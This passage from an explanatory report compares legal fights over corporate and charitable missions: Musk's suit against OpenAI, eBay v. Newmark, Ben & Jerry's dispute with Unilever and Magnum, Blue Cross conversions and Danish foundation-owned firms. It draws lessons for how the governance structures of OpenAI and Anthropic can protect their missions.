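Musk sued in August 2024, and his complaint grew to 26 claims against OpenAI, its leaders, Microsoft and others. His central claim was that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. He had only emails, not a written gift agreement. Donors in such cases usually have one, according to *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, an article from Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' rights.

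Some of the emails helped Musk. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing about a for-profit arm, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Greg Brockman gave similar assurances, but in November he wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

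Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to halt OpenAI's restructuring. She called the question of whether Musk's gifts had created a trust "a toss-up". OpenAI had evidence that Musk once considered turning it into a for-profit company himself, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for its assets. But she wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes serious and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial. In January 2026 she ruled that a jury should hear the disputed evidence.

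A donor who sues over the misuse of charitable money and seeks the recovery for himself would take money from the charity, as Musk's suit showed. In January 2026 he asked for more than $100 billion of the charity's alleged gains to go to him personally. His expert multiplied the company's value by the charity's share, then by the portion of that stake the expert attributed to Musk's donations. If the company was worth $500 billion, the charity owned 26% and Musk's gifts accounted for half of that stake, the charity would owe him $65 billion, or half its wealth.

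Three weeks before the trial, Musk asked the court to return the gains to the charity instead. He also asked it to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the October 2025 restructuring and supervise OpenAI's future product releases. In its reply, OpenAI (2026) argued that only someone entitled to sue on the charity's behalf could recover money for it, and the judge had already ruled that Musk was not. Atkins (2026) reported in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* that Gonzalez Rogers doubted she had the authority to grant his requests. A donor may therefore have no right to sue on a charity's behalf, even though suing for himself could harm it.

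The jury never reached that problem because, on May 18, 2026, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, after less than two hours of deliberation, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said the evidence was substantial enough that she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

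The deadline depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. For fraud, California allows three years from that point, so a claim filed in August 2024 was too late if he could have discovered the facts before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to several warnings:

- In 2017, by his own testimony, Musk began to suspect that he was being swindled.
- In August 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm.
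- In March 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the public announcement.
- In July 2019, Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment.

In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He later argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have understood the full extent until 2023. Nothing in the pretrial record suggested that Altman had told Musk the size of the profit cap or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of the charity's intellectual property into the for-profit company.

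Gradual change is hard for donors to challenge in court. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced the argument that the charity still controlled everything and that the caps protected the mission. By the time the company looked like an ordinary business, the deadline for challenging the early steps had passed. California's attorney general has longer, because section 12596 of the Government Code allows ten years for suits to enforce a charitable trust. The state could in principle have challenged the 2019 transfers until 2029, except for any claims it gave up in the 2025 agreement.

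The jurors in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. Both sides had presented the trial as one that would define AI governance for a decade, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, but no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke its terms. The verdict also leaves open whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. Musk didn't try to stop that deal when OpenAI disclosed it, and his expert on nonprofits testified that his concern was with earlier changes.

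Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because when he should have known was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's factual findings. She had also split the case into two phases, and a party usually has to wait for a final judgment on every claim before appealing. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by early December 2026.

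### eBay v. Newmark

In Musk's case, a donor accused a nonprofit of becoming too commercial. Craigslist, the online classifieds site, was a for-profit corporation whose founder had little interest in profit. A stockholder sued because it believed the law required the company to give profit more weight.

Craig Newmark and the chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, charged for very few listings and ran Craigslist as a community service. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and started a competing site in the United States in 2007. Newmark and Buckmaster held all the other shares and two of the three board seats. In January 2008 they adopted three defenses against eBay:

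- They staggered the directors' terms, which took away eBay's ability to elect a director on its own.
- They offered one new share for every five to any stockholder who gave Craigslist the first chance to buy their shares. They accepted and eBay refused, so its stake fell to just under 25%.
- They adopted a "poison pill", which would let other stockholders buy cheap new shares, and so dilute eBay, if eBay bought more stock.

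Craigslist's controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, argued that their poison pill protected the company's culture because eBay might otherwise buy control from their heirs after they died and start charging users. In *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010), Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected that defense. He saw nothing wrong with a community service that made little money, but wrote that a for-profit corporation with other stockholders was "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends". Its directors had to promote the company's value for stockholders.

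Chandler struck down the poison pill and the share offer but allowed the directors' staggered terms. He did not order Craigslist to raise its prices, and eBay had not asked him to. Newmark and Buckmaster lost their legal argument for protecting the site's culture after their deaths, but that culture survived because they still held a majority of the votes and could go on running the site much as before. In 2015 eBay sold its stake back to Craigslist.

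The decision worried founders who planned to bring in investors, because a minority stockholder might persuade a court to undo measures that directors had taken to defend a mission for its own sake. Supporters were already proposing benefit corporations as a solution. Maryland had passed the first benefit corporation law five months earlier, and advocates then cited Chandler's opinion as a reason for other states to follow. Delaware did so in 2013.

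Public benefit corporation status would probably have helped Craigslist defend its poison pill, because its directors could have weighed users' interests against eBay's. It would have helped less with the share offer, because Newmark and Buckmaster received shares through it and so had a conflict of interest.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's social mission depended on a contract with its parent company. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for that mission. Unilever took charge of finance and operations and chose the chief executive. Most of the board's members, called Class I directors, picked their own successors, much as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do.

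The arrangement lasted about two decades without a major court fight. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued to sell there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued. A federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled in December 2022.

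Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by suppressing its political statements, including some supporting Palestinian refugees. It later alleged that Unilever had dismissed its chief executive over the brand's activism. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

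While the suit continued, the independent directors lost their seats. In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent. Retroactive nine-year term limits then forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). By January 2026, only two of the eight board members remained, the chief executive and a Unilever appointee. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) also reported an allegation that Magnum had changed the bylaws to let the board meet without any independent directors.

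McQuiston (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* that the brand's charitable foundation had joined the case after the parent stopped paying funds it had approved under the acquisition agreement.

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the plain meaning of the merger agreement did not give the Class I directors or the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who could sit on the board. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and they could sue in their own names over the missed payments. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) described Magnum as the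 main defendant in the remaining claims. Mittal is separately suing both companies for defamation in San Francisco.

The agreement gave the independent board a mission but, on Castel's reading, no right to sue in the company's name to enforce most of it. The people who could authorize the company to sue its parent now answered to that parent. The surviving claims concern rules and payments that a judge can check against a text, which is much easier than deciding whether Unilever had shown enough respect for a "social mission".

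The Anthropic trust has a stronger position on paper because it elects directors through its own class of stock rather than relying on a parent company's promise. But Magnum emptied the independent board without abolishing it, which is a reason to read the trust's terms on eligibility and amendment closely.

### The conversion of nonprofit health insurers

In the 1990s, state officials had to decide what a nonprofit owes the public when its business passes to investors. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint's stock to the public in 1993. The nonprofit argued that it had not converted and owed nothing to charity, because it still existed and held the remaining stock. After objections from legislators and the advocacy group Consumers Union, it offered $100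 million over 20 years.

The Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans in California, had at first let the restructuring proceed. But when Blue Cross needed approval for later changes, the department demanded the full value of the nonprofit's assets in return. In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion and handed over more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint stock, over 30 times its earlier offer. The money funded two new grant-making charities, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which still exist.

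The regulators preserved the charitable money but not the nonprofit insurer. WellPoint became an ordinary investor-owned company, now part of Elevance Health, and the two foundations did not run it. In 2025, California and Delaware instead left OpenAI's charity in control of the business. That gives the OpenAI Foundation influence over safety that the California Endowment never had over insurance, but it also leaves most of the charity's wealth dependent on the company it is supposed to restrain.

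Regulators sometimes blocked a conversion. CareFirst, the Blue Cross insurer in Maryland and neighboring areas, planned to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, rejected the plan in 2003. He found that the board had not secured a fair price, and he criticized the large payments it had arranged for executives. CareFirst remains a nonprofit. Because the sale needed his approval, Larsen could stop it without proving in court that the directors had betrayed their mission.

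Researchers disagree about how much customers lost when insurers converted to for-profit status. In a 2003 Milbank Quarterly study of Blue Cross conversions in several states, Mark Hall and Christopher Conover found little evidence that insurance had become harder to get or afford. Leemore Dafny's *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019) uses a larger dataset, covering conversions in 11 states, and finds no significant rise in premiums on average. But where the converting insurer had a large market share, premiums rose by roughly 13%, and its rivals raised theirs too. Nonprofit status seems to have restrained prices mainly where competition was too weak to do so.

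### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark provides the best evidence that a nonprofit can control a large business for a long time. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk's stock but about 77% of its votes. These foundations have no owners, and their founders can't take the assets back. A government agency supervises foundations that own businesses, and these foundations need official permission to change their charters.

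Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish firms in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). They found that foundations kept their holdings longer and replaced managers less often, and that their companies borrowed less and were more likely to survive. This is good evidence that foundation control can be stable, but weaker evidence that it makes companies more likely to survive, since founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when it is already successful.

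In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies performed better financially when they were more separate from the foundations that owned them, as judged partly by how much their boards overlapped. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors with some distance judge the company more objectively, as an outside owner would. OpenAI has little of this separation, since most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

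Danish foundations do use their power. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation on how to renew the board. The following month, the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. This happened without a lawsuit, and the company's staff did not threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. But the foundation acted because it wanted a faster commercial recovery, which served both its mission and its financial interest.

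Danish research therefore provides little evidence about what a foundation would do if its mission required the company to give up a lot of money. Many Danish foundations exist partly to help the company prosper, while OpenAI's charity is supposed to put humanity's interests first. Novo Nordisk could also pay for its growth largely from profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money from investors, who can demand changes in return, as SoftBank did at OpenAI.

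### Where missions survived

A mission was most likely to survive when its defenders could use a power they already had, without suing. Newmark and Buckmaster had a majority of the votes, Danish foundations have voting control, and Larsen could withhold his approval. Musk and the Ben & Jerry's directors had to ask a judge for help, and they lost much of their case because of when they sued or on whose behalf. The special stock that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust hold gives the more durable, first kind of protection, but employees and suppliers can still defeat it, as OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows.

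The timing of objections also mattered. Larsen acted before CareFirst's sale closed, and California's regulators acted while Blue Cross still needed something from them. Musk sued more than five years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm, when investors already had billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires advance notice of a change of control, which reduces the risk that California will object too late, but it does not help donors or the public.

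Specific promises were easier to enforce than general ones. Regulators could put a price on Blue Cross's assets, and Castel let claims over missed payments and board eligibility continue. No court in the four disputes ordered a company to run its business differently for the sake of its mission. A promise to develop AI for humanity's benefit is general, like Ben & Jerry's social mission. A promise to withhold a model until it passes a named test would give a judge something definite to enforce, if someone had the right to bring the case in time.
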